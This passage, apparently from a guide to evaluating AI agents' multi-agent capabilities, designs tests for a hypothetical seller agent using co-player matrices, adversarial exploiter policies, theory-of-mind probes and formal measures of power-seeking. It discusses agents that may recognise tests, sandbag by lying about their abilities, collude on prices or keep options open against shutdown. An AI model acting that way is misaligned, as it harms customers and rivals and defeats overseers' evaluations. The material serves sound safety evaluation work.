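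In "resident" mode, the focal players are the majority. For the seller agent, this could mean three copies and one stranger, which would show whether the copies gang up on the stranger. In "visitor" mode, the focal players are the minority. A test with one copy and three strangers could show whether the copy adapts to the strangers or starts to control them. Melting Pot also runs tests in which every player is a copy of one policy, to see what would happen if everybody behaved the same way.

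The main score is the average reward of the focal players only:

score = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the m focal players

This is a good measure of how well the agent does, but a dangerous capability evaluation should also measure what happens to everyone else. Leibo and colleagues suggest calculating the same average for the background players as a secondary measure. The evaluator can compare this average with the one when an ordinary seller replaces the agent, and should also include the buyers' losses.

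Leibo and colleagues found several agents that did well in training but badly with players they hadn't trained with. Some had trained to maximise the whole group's reward, so they had learned only to cooperate, and background players that defected could exploit them.

A later contest showed how people adapt to a test. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams' entries faced 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. The top entries tended to do best where cooperation wasn't necessary, and the organisers reported that the winner had written fixed rules for particular games.

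*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to language models. The contest included haggling, strikes and alliances between villages, and all 25 teams built their agents around the same 9-billion-parameter model. Several participants said their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. The model is small and old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. But the company that built the seller agent could also tune it to a known test, so the evaluator should keep some of the co-players secret.

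### What each kind of co-player is good for

Scripted co-players follow rules that the evaluator writes, such as "match the lowest price" or "cut prices for three rounds after anyone undercuts you". They behave the same way every time, and evaluators know their true costs and intentions, so they can easily check whether the seller agent has worked these out. Smith and colleagues based theirs on familiar human types, including naive altruists and people who cooperate only if others do. However, scripts only cover behaviour that somebody thought of, and they usually can't hold a real conversation.

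Held-out trained agents are less predictable. An evaluator can train them in the same market with different rewards, perhaps one for winning customers and another for keeping promises, and keep them out of the seller agent's training. Leibo and colleagues built many of their background players this way and used simple code to combine some of the learned behaviours. One of these players cleaned a shared river only when others were cleaning it. The evaluator still needs to check these agents, because training may not produce the intended behaviour.

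Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, are probably the closest match to the other firms' agents that the seller agent will negotiate with. They can also reply to anything it says. But providers update them, so the evaluator has to record the exact version. They may also be easy to beat. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that was trained to bargain and earned more than twice the reward of larger models, including GPT-5.4, on held-out tests. If the seller agent gets a better deal than a frontier model would, that may only show ordinary specialist skill, so the evaluator has to look at how it got the deal.

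Tests with human co-players give the best evidence of how an agent will behave with human customers, but they are slow and expensive. The evaluator also needs the participants' consent and has to limit what they can lose. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, which Hu and colleagues reduced by having two people play each shuffled deck, one with each agent, and by alternating which agent participants met first.

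### Co-players trained to exploit the agent

All of these co-players could miss a weakness that a determined opponent would find. Evaluators can look for such weaknesses by freezing the agent's policy and training a second agent to beat it. The frozen policy is part of the second agent's environment, so evaluators can train the second agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary, trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner, won 86% of the time. It never stood up but lay on the ground in strange positions, and the runner fell over or went the wrong way. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner,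 the runner won 99% of the time. The adversary was evidently bad at blocking and won because of what the runner saw.

The robots were not especially strong players, but much stronger agents can also be vulnerable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. Human experts could learn the trick and use it on other Go programs, although the adversary itself lost to amateurs.

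Fixing the weakness was hard. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the attack and no longer lost to the original adversary. After further training, that adversary won 92% of games. They then tried nine rounds of attack and defence, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final program, still beat it 81% of the time, although this attack worked less well when the program searched further ahead. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play may be the cause, since an agent that only meets opponents like itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

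Language models have similar problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B in a game about trust and dividing resources. The agent did badly at first, but began to exploit the other model after about 50 training steps. The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano. The agent failed to exploit an opponent that had been trained to play something like tit-for-tat, and learned to cooperate with it instead. Both exploited models are weaker than today's best, so an evaluator should repeat the test with current ones.

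The evaluator can use this method on the seller agent in two ways. One is to train a rival against the frozen seller agent, to find out whether a hostile firm could get it to reveal secrets or join a price agreement. The other is to freeze the rival and train a copy of the seller agent, to find out how much the copy could learn to extract. A failed search doesn't prove much in either case, because a different method or more training might have succeeded, so the report should state how much training the search used.

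### Why one rating can mislead

With so many pairings, it is tempting to reduce the results to one number per agent. The most common way is the Elo system, which comes from chess. It predicts that X will beat Y with probability

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400))

where R_X and R_Y are their ratings. Now suppose that X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time and Z beats X 70% of the time. Each agent wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every match. It is wrong by 20 percentage points every time, and it hides the fact that each agent has an opponent it can reliably exploit.

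No set of Elo ratings can match all the win rates in this cycle. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points, so adding the three leads around the cycle would put X about 442 points above itself. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proves that Elo can match all the win rates only if the corresponding leads sum to zero around every cycle.

The choice of opponents also affects the ratings. If we add a near-copy of Y to the group, X's average win rate rises to 57% and Z's falls to 43%, although no agent plays differently. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), such clones can distort Elo ratings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that when agents beat one another in a cycle, even long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays. A company could therefore make its agent look weaker or stronger by choosing its opponents.

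Go has a real cycle, since amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Even so, Elo is often a fair summary of general strength. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions cycles in StarCraft II and Dota 2 but finds that a simple ranking still seems to hold for many players. Smith and colleagues checked their Elo ranking against several other methods, including ones based on voting, and got the same top three agents. But an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know about the exceptions to the ranking.

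The simplest remedy is to report the result for every opponent, along with the worst case. Suppose the evaluator replaces an ordinary seller with the seller agent and measures how much each of five kinds of rival loses per round as a result. The losses are −$2, $0, $3, $4 and $55 (again invented). The average is $12, but a malicious user could look for the kind of rival that loses $55. The largest of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck, so the evaluator should repeat that pairing with new markets before reporting it.

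### Simple games and realistic settings

The evaluator also has to choose a setting. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma are easy to interpret but provide little information about complex situations, while in complex scenarios it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Party games such as *Among Us* fall between the two. They involve plenty of conversation and have a clear winner, but lying is part of the game, as bluffing is in poker, so a lie is better evidence of capability than of propensity.

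| | Abstract games | Party games | Realistic work settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Two sellers choose high or low prices | *Among Us*, Diplomacy | A simulated shop with customers, suppliers and rivals |
| **Control** | High: the evaluator can change one payoff at a time | Medium: the rules are fixed, but conversation is open-ended | Low: many things change at once |
| **Scoring** | Exact | Easy for wins, harder for individual messages | Often requires judgement about who was harmed and how |
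| **Contamination by training data** | High for famous games, but easy to disguise | High: people discuss strategies online | Lower if the scenario is new and private |
| **Resemblance to deployment** | Low | Low for most jobs | High, if the details are right |

Contamination matters because a model that has read about the Prisoner's Dilemma may repeat a well-known answer instead of working out what to do. To check for this, *MLE-bench* (2024) rewrote the descriptions of 75 machine-learning competitions to hide where they came from, and GPT-4o did about as well as on the originals. An evaluator can do the same with a game by changing the story and the numbers but keeping the order of the payoffs.

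Language models also react to wording that has nothing to do with the game, so the result needs careful interpretation. Disguising the game in several different ways helps separate this effect from memory. If the agent behaves one way in the famous version and another way in all the disguised ones, memory is a likely explanation. If its behaviour changes with every story, the wording is probably responsible.

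Another reason not to rely on simple games is that the agent may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The foundation considers this a particular risk in simulations that look very different from a model's normal work. It suggests measuring one property at a time across many tasks, then using full scenarios to check whether those measurements predict what happens. This seems sensible for the seller agent too. If it bluffs well in an abstract market but not in a simulated shop, the evaluator should find out whether it lacks the skill there, has no reason to use it, or has noticed the test.

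### A test matrix for the seller agent

The matrix below combines the co-players with three settings. The bargaining game replaces a party game because its private information and open conversation are closer to the agent's job.

| Co-players | Abstract pricing game | Bargaining game | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own copies** | Fill all four seats. Do prices stay high? | Skip | Give the agent to two competing shops. Do they stop competing? |
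| **Other training runs** | Run full cross-play. Which high prices depend on shared conventions? | Can they understand each other's offers and threats? | Skip |
| **Scripted sellers** | Can the agent tell which rivals can afford to match a price cut? | Does it mislead a partner that believes everything? | Repeat whichever script lost most |
| **Held-out trained agents** | Test one copy among three strangers, then three copies with one stranger | Does it make conflicting promises to different partners? | Skip at first |
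| **Frontier models** | Skip | Does it get better deals, and by what means? | Let them act for rival firms and suppliers |
| **People** | Skip | Use small stakes and informed volunteers | Let volunteers act as customers |
| **Trained exploiters** | How much training do they need to make the agent lose money? | Can they get it to reveal its costs? | Can they turn it against its own customers? |

For each test, the evaluator should record the agent's profit, each co-player's profit and what the buyers paid, then repeat the test with an ordinary seller in the agent's place. With a hundred independent markets, the evaluator could measure a 70% success rate to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to detect large effects. The abstract games and scripts take few resources to run, so it makes sense to run them first and use the results to choose which of the more demanding tests to expand.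 The evaluator should hold back some agents and shop scenarios until the company has finished changing the agent.

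## Testing whether an agent understands other players' intentions and strategies

Scripted rivals are a good starting point for testing whether the seller agent understands other players. The evaluator needs separate tests for whether the agent can state what another player believes or will do, whether it acts on that information, and whether the model represents it internally, because a language model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

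An agent that can describe a rival's weaknesses but never exploits them can still be a safety risk, because its user could ask for the description and act on it. An agent that exploits weaknesses it can't describe would look harmless in any test made up only of questions.

### Forecasting a rival's next move

Suppose the seller agent faces a scripted rival that is either a retaliator, which matches a price cut 90% of the time, or an accommodator, which matches one 20% of the time. The evaluator tells the agent these rates and that the two kinds are equally common, but not which kind it is facing. The chance that the rival will match a first cut is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

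The agent cuts its price and the rival matches it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the rival is a retaliator:

P(retaliator | match) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The chance that the rival will match the next cut is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77. If the rival had not matched the first cut, the 0.82 would have been 0.11, and the chance of it matching the next cut would have been 0.28.

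The evaluator asks the agent for this probability before each cut and needs a way to score the answers. One option is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the rival matches and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of a match is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The agent can't reduce q(1 − q), which comes from the randomness in the rival's choice. The other part is zero only if the agent forecasts exactly q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, forecasters get the best expected score by giving their true estimate. The absolute difference between p and x isn't proper. With q = 0.77, a forecaster who answered 0.77 would expect an error of 0.35, while one who forecast a match with certainty would expect only 0.23.

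The table shows expected Brier scores for four forecasts after one matched cut.

| Forecast | Possible explanation | Expected score | Excess over the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Correct reasoning | 0.176 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Treats the rival as certainly a retaliator | 0.192 | 0.016 |
| 0.55 | Learned nothing from the match | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | Expects the rival to repeat its last move | 0.227 | 0.052 |

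These differences are small compared with the luck in a single round, where even the ideal forecast scores 0.05 or 0.60 depending on what the rival does. With a scripted rival, the evaluator can avoid most of this noise by comparing each forecast with 0.77 instead of the outcome. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for a neural network that predicted the behaviour of simple random agents. Given up to ten of an agent's past actions, the network made predictions close to those of exact Bayesian inference.

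As in matching pennies, an agent can forecast well here using only counting and arithmetic. To test whether the agent can attribute beliefs to a rival, the evaluator needs a rival that holds a false belief.

### False beliefs and small changes to the story

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can separate what is true from what another person believes. A child watches somebody put an object in one place and leave the room, then sees the object moved. The child has to predict where the person will look for it. An evaluator could give a similar test to an agent that sells goods in a market. A rival reads a supplier's price list on Monday but misses a change on Tuesday that the agent sees. The evaluator then asks the agent what the rival will think its own costs are on Wednesday.

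Researchers have argued for years over whether language models can understand what others are thinking. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 false-belief stories, newly written so that the models couldn't have memorised them, by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman responded by slightly changing such stories. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 answered the original story correctly but answered the changed one as if the person still held the false belief. This suggests it had learned what usually happens in these stories and wasn't working out what the person knew.

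The early models may have needed more help or more time to think. *FANToM* (2023) noted that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved scores, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argued that models trained to reason before answering are more robust. But a table in the 2026 paper, using data from another study, gives reason for caution. On reworded stories in which a character held a false belief, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting scored 97%, compared with 38.5% for GPT-4o. On stories in which the character's belief was true, o1 scored only 49%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-4o. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 99.5% on the false-belief stories and 28.5% on the true-belief ones. The reasoning models apparently answered as if the belief were false even when it was true, the same mistake found in the transparent-bag test.

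Evaluators should use pairs of stories, one with a false belief and one without, and give credit only if the agent gets both right. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) took further precautions in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their test, one character paints a cup blue, another paints it red, and a third sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete a sentence saying what colour the third character thinks the cup is. Every story mentions two colours, in varying order, so the model can't succeed by copying the only colour mentioned or by always repeating the last one.

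These precautions made a large difference in a harder task about what one character thinks another believes. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when only one colour appeared but 28% when two did, below the 50% expected from guessing between them. On the simpler painting task, three models with 7 billion parameters succeeded regardless of the order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the third character saw, one 7-billion-parameter model switched its answer to the other colour in 99% of cases. They also cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 open models and found that larger ones responded more to what characters could know.

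Ullman's objection is therefore no longer a good reason to think that language models can't track false beliefs at all, but it is still a good reason to distrust any test that doesn't include changed versions of its questions. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, describes a role-playing test in which models write out their thoughts before speaking. Even strong models did worse than people on this test, especially on false beliefs.

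Test results also depend on what the model has to infer, and from what. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports GPT-4's results on paired stories about everyday events. GPT-4 got both versions right 97% of the time when it had to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, 79% when it had to predict the character's action, and 40% when it had to infer a belief from an action. GPT-4 is an old model, but the seller agent will often have to infer beliefs from actions, because it sees its rivals' prices and not what they have read.

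The evaluator could write versions of the price-list story in which the rival sees the new list, hears about the change from a colleague, or misses two changes that cancel out. For each version, the evaluator knows in advance whether the right answer changes.

### Whether the agent acts on what it knows

All of these tests consist of questions, but the seller agent's job is to set prices. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Language models may not reason consistently from one question to the next, so a model that can predict an opponent's move may not use the prediction, though we usually assume a person would.

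The measure of adaptation is regret, the reward that the best response to a co-player would have earned minus the reward that the agent did earn:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over all rounds

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play would give an average regret of 1 per round. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time, yet its average regret was 0.86. A simple program that played the winning reply to each of the model's predictions would have had an average regret of 0.12.

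Forgetting their predictions was only part of the models' problem. When the prompt gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B, its opponent's next move, the model's regret was still 0.24. A basic learning program that started without knowing the payoffs had a regret of 0.08.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 64% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to its moves. All these models are weak by current standards, so we can infer little about today's agents from the sizes of the gaps. But the results show that evaluators can't use prediction accuracy as a substitute for regret, or regret as a substitute for prediction accuracy.

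An agent may have high regret because it is deliberately playing the Nash equilibrium, rather than because it misunderstands the other player. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers consider equilibrium play the proper goal. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do should tell it to earn as much as possible against the specific rival it faces.

### Swapping the rival's hidden type

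The seller agent might also adapt to something other than the rival, such as a change in demand. To rule this out, the evaluator can run the market twice with the same costs, opening prices, buyers and first message from the rival, changing only whether the rival is a retaliator or an accommodator. Until the agent's first price cut, the two runs look identical to it, so it should behave the same way in both, apart from its own randomness. If it doesn't, some detail of the test reveals the rival's type. After the first cut, any systematic difference must come from how the rival responds.

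In the earlier invented example, an agent gains $40 from an unmatched price cut and loses $40 from a matched one. A cut therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40 = $24 against an accommodator and loses an average of $32 against a retaliator. The best response is to cut against accommodators and hold the price against retaliators. Averaged over the two types, regret is $16 a round for an agent that always cuts and $12 for one that never cuts.

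No agent can reduce its regret to zero, because it has to try a cut to find out which type of rival it is facing. An agent that cuts once, then keeps cutting only if the rival didn't match, loses an average of $4 in the first round and earns an average of $8 in each later round, for a total of $68 over ten rounds. An agent that knew the rival's type from the start would make $120, so the learner's regret is $52, compared with $120 for never cutting and $160 for always cutting. This learner is a fairer benchmark for the seller agent than an agent that already knows the rival's type.

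The two types must also require different behaviour from the agent. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking this by playing the best response to one type against the other. In the invented market, playing the wrong response would lose $24 or $32 a round, so the test can detect whether the agent adapts.

Still, the agent could pass simply by habitually stopping its price cuts after the rival matches one. The evaluator can check for this by creating situations where a match has a different explanation. For example, a supplier might announce a rebate that leads every seller to cut prices on the same day. A match on that day is little evidence of whether the rival retaliates, so it shouldn't deter the agent from cutting again. The evaluator could also let the agent watch the rival respond to another seller's cut before the agent makes any cuts. Only an agent that reasons about the rival, rather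 than repeating what has worked for it, would use this evidence.

### Games that require perspective-taking

Interactive games can test prediction and action together. *Evaluating AI Agents for Dangerous (Cognitive) Capabilities*, the abstract of a talk, argues for such games on the grounds that psychological tests may not be valid for AI agents. It reports that agents playing a cooperative game used inferences about each other's minds and sometimes hid their intentions, but it gives no figures.

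*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game to test how well agents reason about other players. In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice gets a code of three different digits and gives a hint for each of the matching keywords. Bob tries to work out the code from the hints. So does Eve, who can see the hints but not the keywords. The players then reveal the code, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each number. Alice's hints have to be clear to Bob and obscure to Eve, so she has to think about what each of them knows.

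Lupu and colleagues adapted a false-belief task to the game. They asked a model playing Eve to guess the keywords. In a separate prompt, they revealed the keywords and asked what a second interceptor would have guessed before the reveal. A model passed the weak version if it gave any answer other than the real keywords, and most models did well. To pass the strong version, it had to repeat its guess from the first prompt. No model, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 10% on the strong version.

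The strong version of the test probably requires more than theory of mind, because someone who understands that a second interceptor doesn't know the words might still suggest a different set of wrong ones. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that success probably requires the model to be consistent with itself.

The results on perspective-taking are harder to explain away. Models playing Alice had to predict Eve's guess after giving their hints. All except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, but she did so on about 52%. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve has no history and must choose among 24 possible codes. Reminding the models that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. If the models had acted on their own predictions, they would have chosen different hints.

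Training on theory-of-mind questions may not help a model play. A version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on such questions did worse than ordinary Llama 3.1-8B both at decoding hints from human players and at intercepting them. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only ten human games. The models tested are also more than a year old, and current ones may not make the same mistakes.

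The evaluator can test the seller agent in a similar way, by showing it the public price history and asking what unit cost a rival would infer from it. If the agent always answers with its own private cost of $6, even when its prices point to a cost of $8, it is confusing what it knows with what the rival can know. This confusion would also limit how well it could bluff.

### Lying scouts and hidden profiles

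Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests with much newer models. In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about something it can't observe, such as which of two routes is faster. The listener depends on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlap, so the lies eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

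Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores the liar once two other scouts contradict it. As the liar became more dishonest, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second strategy.

Having a scout lie to a listener is a useful test of the listener's resistance to bad information, but it doesn't require much theory of mind. The listener has to remember who reported what, notice contradictions, and discount an unreliable source without being prompted. It doesn't have to work out why the scout lies. It could identify a broken sensor with the same error rate in the same way, by counting contradictions.

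To test whether an agent understands intentions, an evaluator could give one scout a motive to mislead, such as a commission whenever travellers take the northern route. A listener that understands this motive should doubt the scout's praise of the northern route but believe its criticism. A listener that only counts errors would trust both kinds of report less. In a test of the seller agent, the scouts could be other sellers who would each gain from a false report about demand.

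The second test uses hidden profiles, a design from research on human groups. Four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire, and then vote between two options. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts that the others lack, and these show that the other option is better. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. When a single agent had all the facts, it chose the right option nearly every time.

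With 400 episodes, the margin of error around 85% is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest. The single agents' results show that the decision wasn't too hard. But a group can fail in several ways. An agent may not realise that the others lack one of its facts, which would be a failure of theory of mind. It may realise this but keep quiet once a majority has formed. Or it may speak up but fail to convince the others, who may be too attached to their first opinion.

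To separate these, the evaluator could ask each agent before the discussion which facts it thinks the others have. The evaluator could also put one test agent in a group with three scripted members that always accept a well-supported new fact. If the group still fails, the test agent caused the failure.

Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have incentives and that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but that they don't tend to act on this unless prompted. This resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues found in far weaker models. Unprompted tests may therefore underestimate capability, so the evaluator should repeat them with a warning that some sources may be lying or that the others may lack important facts. If the agent does much better with the warning, it had the skill but wasn't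 using it, and a user who wanted to exploit a rival could give it the same prompt.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

An evaluator can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent represents a rival's beliefs or relies on a habit that gives the same result. Riemer and colleagues think this difference matters little, because they judge a capability by the problem it solves and not by how the agent solves it. That is mostly right for an evaluator who only wants to know what the agent can do in the tested market. The difference matters more in new situations, where a habit is likely to fail and a general model of other players may not.

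*Machine Theory of Mind* is a good starting point because its network, ToMnet, was trained only to predict other agents. In one experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues, agents moved around a grid and could see only the squares near them. Each had to visit one location and then return to its favourite object. Sometimes the objects swapped places while the agent was away. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it behaved as if its favourite object were still in the old place. ToMnet could see the whole grid, yet it predicted that the agent would act on its outdated information. It learned this even when its training included no such swaps, although it overestimated how much distant changes would affect an agent.

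Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained the grid agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. They pointed out that an agent's reports and actions both came from the same internal state, so an agent could report a belief accurately even though the report played no part in its choice of move. The same problem comes up when researchers look for beliefs inside a language model.

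The usual tool is a linear probe. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations, h, for many texts where they know the answer to some question, such as whether a rival thinks the seller agent's costs are high. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the answer:

P(rival thinks costs are high) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't do much reasoning itself. If it predicts well on texts the researchers didn't use to fit it, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

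Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, stories about what characters see and believe. In one, a colleague swaps a barista's oat milk for almond milk, and the barista, Noor, either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement about it, then trained probes on the model's internal activity to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it. Probes on many parts of the model could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most parts could not usefully predict the character's belief, but those on a group of parts in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

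A probe is informative about theory of mind only if it still works when a character's belief differs from the facts. Nguyen notes that even a model with 70 million parameters can accurately represent the beliefs of an all-knowing observer, which are just the facts stated in the story.

Even then, the probe may just be picking up information from the input. In the seller agent's market, rivals usually judge its costs from its past prices. A probe for their beliefs could succeed by using those prices, even if the agent never considers what anybody thinks. The evaluator can fit a second probe to the price history alone and check whether the first one does better. The evaluator can also collect transcripts with the same price history but different beliefs, for instance because the rival has seen an invoice in one and heard a false rumour in another. If a probe fitted to the invoice cases also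 works on the rumour cases, it probably isn't just responding to particular words. Shuffling the labels also helps, since a probe that still seems to work on shuffled labels is fitting noise.

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations in the direction that their probe associated with false statements that the character believes. Accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%, while pushing in a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 95% to 85%, so the intervention partly made the model more inclined to expect false beliefs. But the share of story pairs with both answers right also rose, from 31% to 58%, which a bias towards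 one answer wouldn't explain.

Steele and colleagues found a case where a perfectly accurate probe would have misidentified the part of the activations that determined a model's answers. They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe on the activations at each colour word could always tell whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But when the researchers changed the part of those activations that controlled the colour in the answer, this affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, which showed that this part didn't separate the two.

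The models made the separation later, at the end of the question. In every case, copying a small part of the activations there from another text switched the answer from the real colour to the one Anna believed. Removing that part from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the models use the representation, but it covers only very short texts and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments didn't test whether the representation also guides decisions in a game.

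The evaluator could fit a probe on the seller agent's activations for whether a rival thinks the seller's costs are high, then push the activations in that direction partway through a negotiation. Suppose the agent normally offers a higher price to rivals that think its costs are high. If it raises its offer after this push, but not after a push of the same size in a random direction, it is probably using its estimate of the rival's belief. If the push changes only the agent's answers to questions about the rival, the agent may set prices using something else. A push that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the agent may store the same information in several places.

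These methods require access to the model's weights, which an outside evaluator may not have. Access is most worth requesting when the agent does badly on the behavioural tests. Nguyen warns that a misaligned model might lie about its theory of mind during an evaluation. If the agent claims not to know what a rival believes but a well-checked probe can read the answer from its activations, the evaluator has good reason to try different prompts or further training before accepting the low score.

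## Measuring power and the pursuit of it

The seller agent can use what it knows about a rival to win a sale or to make the rival rely on it. That reliance would give the seller influence over many later sales, and an evaluator can learn little about this influence from the profit on one sale. Power is the ability to achieve many possible goals, so measuring it means asking what the agent could achieve if it had a different goal.

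Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of power. Nobody can calculate the two best-known ones exactly for a language-model agent, but they help an evaluator choose practical measurements and notice what those measurements miss.

### The ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define POWER (their capitals) as the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over many possible goals:

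POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state and R is a goal, which gives a reward for each state. V*(s, R) is the highest total reward an agent starting in s could expect under that goal, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. E averages over the goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change its current state. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

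Suppose a seller can be uncommitted, tied to supplier X, or tied to supplier Y. An uncommitted seller can wait or sign with either supplier, but a contract lasts forever. Each possible goal gives each of these three states a random reward between 0 and 1.

A seller tied to X collects the same reward forever, and this reward averages 1/2 across all goals. An uncommitted seller can choose whichever state has the highest reward, and the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4. So signing reduces the seller's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2. Signing may still be the right decision for a particular goal. If the rewards under that goal are 0.2 for staying uncommitted, 0.9 for X and 0.4 for Y, the seller should sign with X immediately.

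Suppose the seller can also close down permanently, and that its reward for doing so is also random. If it gives most weight to rewards in the distant future, closing down is best for only about one goal in four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in many environments, including some where an agent can be shut down, the best policy for most goals is to keep options open. However, these results apply to the best possible policies and to most possible goals. The seller agent doesn't play perfectly, and nobody picked its training goal at random, so the results don't show that it seeks power.

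### The ability to influence the future

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a definition that doesn't require any goals. They measure how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future states:

empowerment(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ)

A₁…Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Sₙ is the state that follows them. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the resulting state reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions.

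In one step, the uncommitted seller can reach three states, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The tied seller can reach only one state, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The uncommitted seller would also have 0 bits if every action gave it the same probabilities of reaching the three states, because its choice would make no difference.

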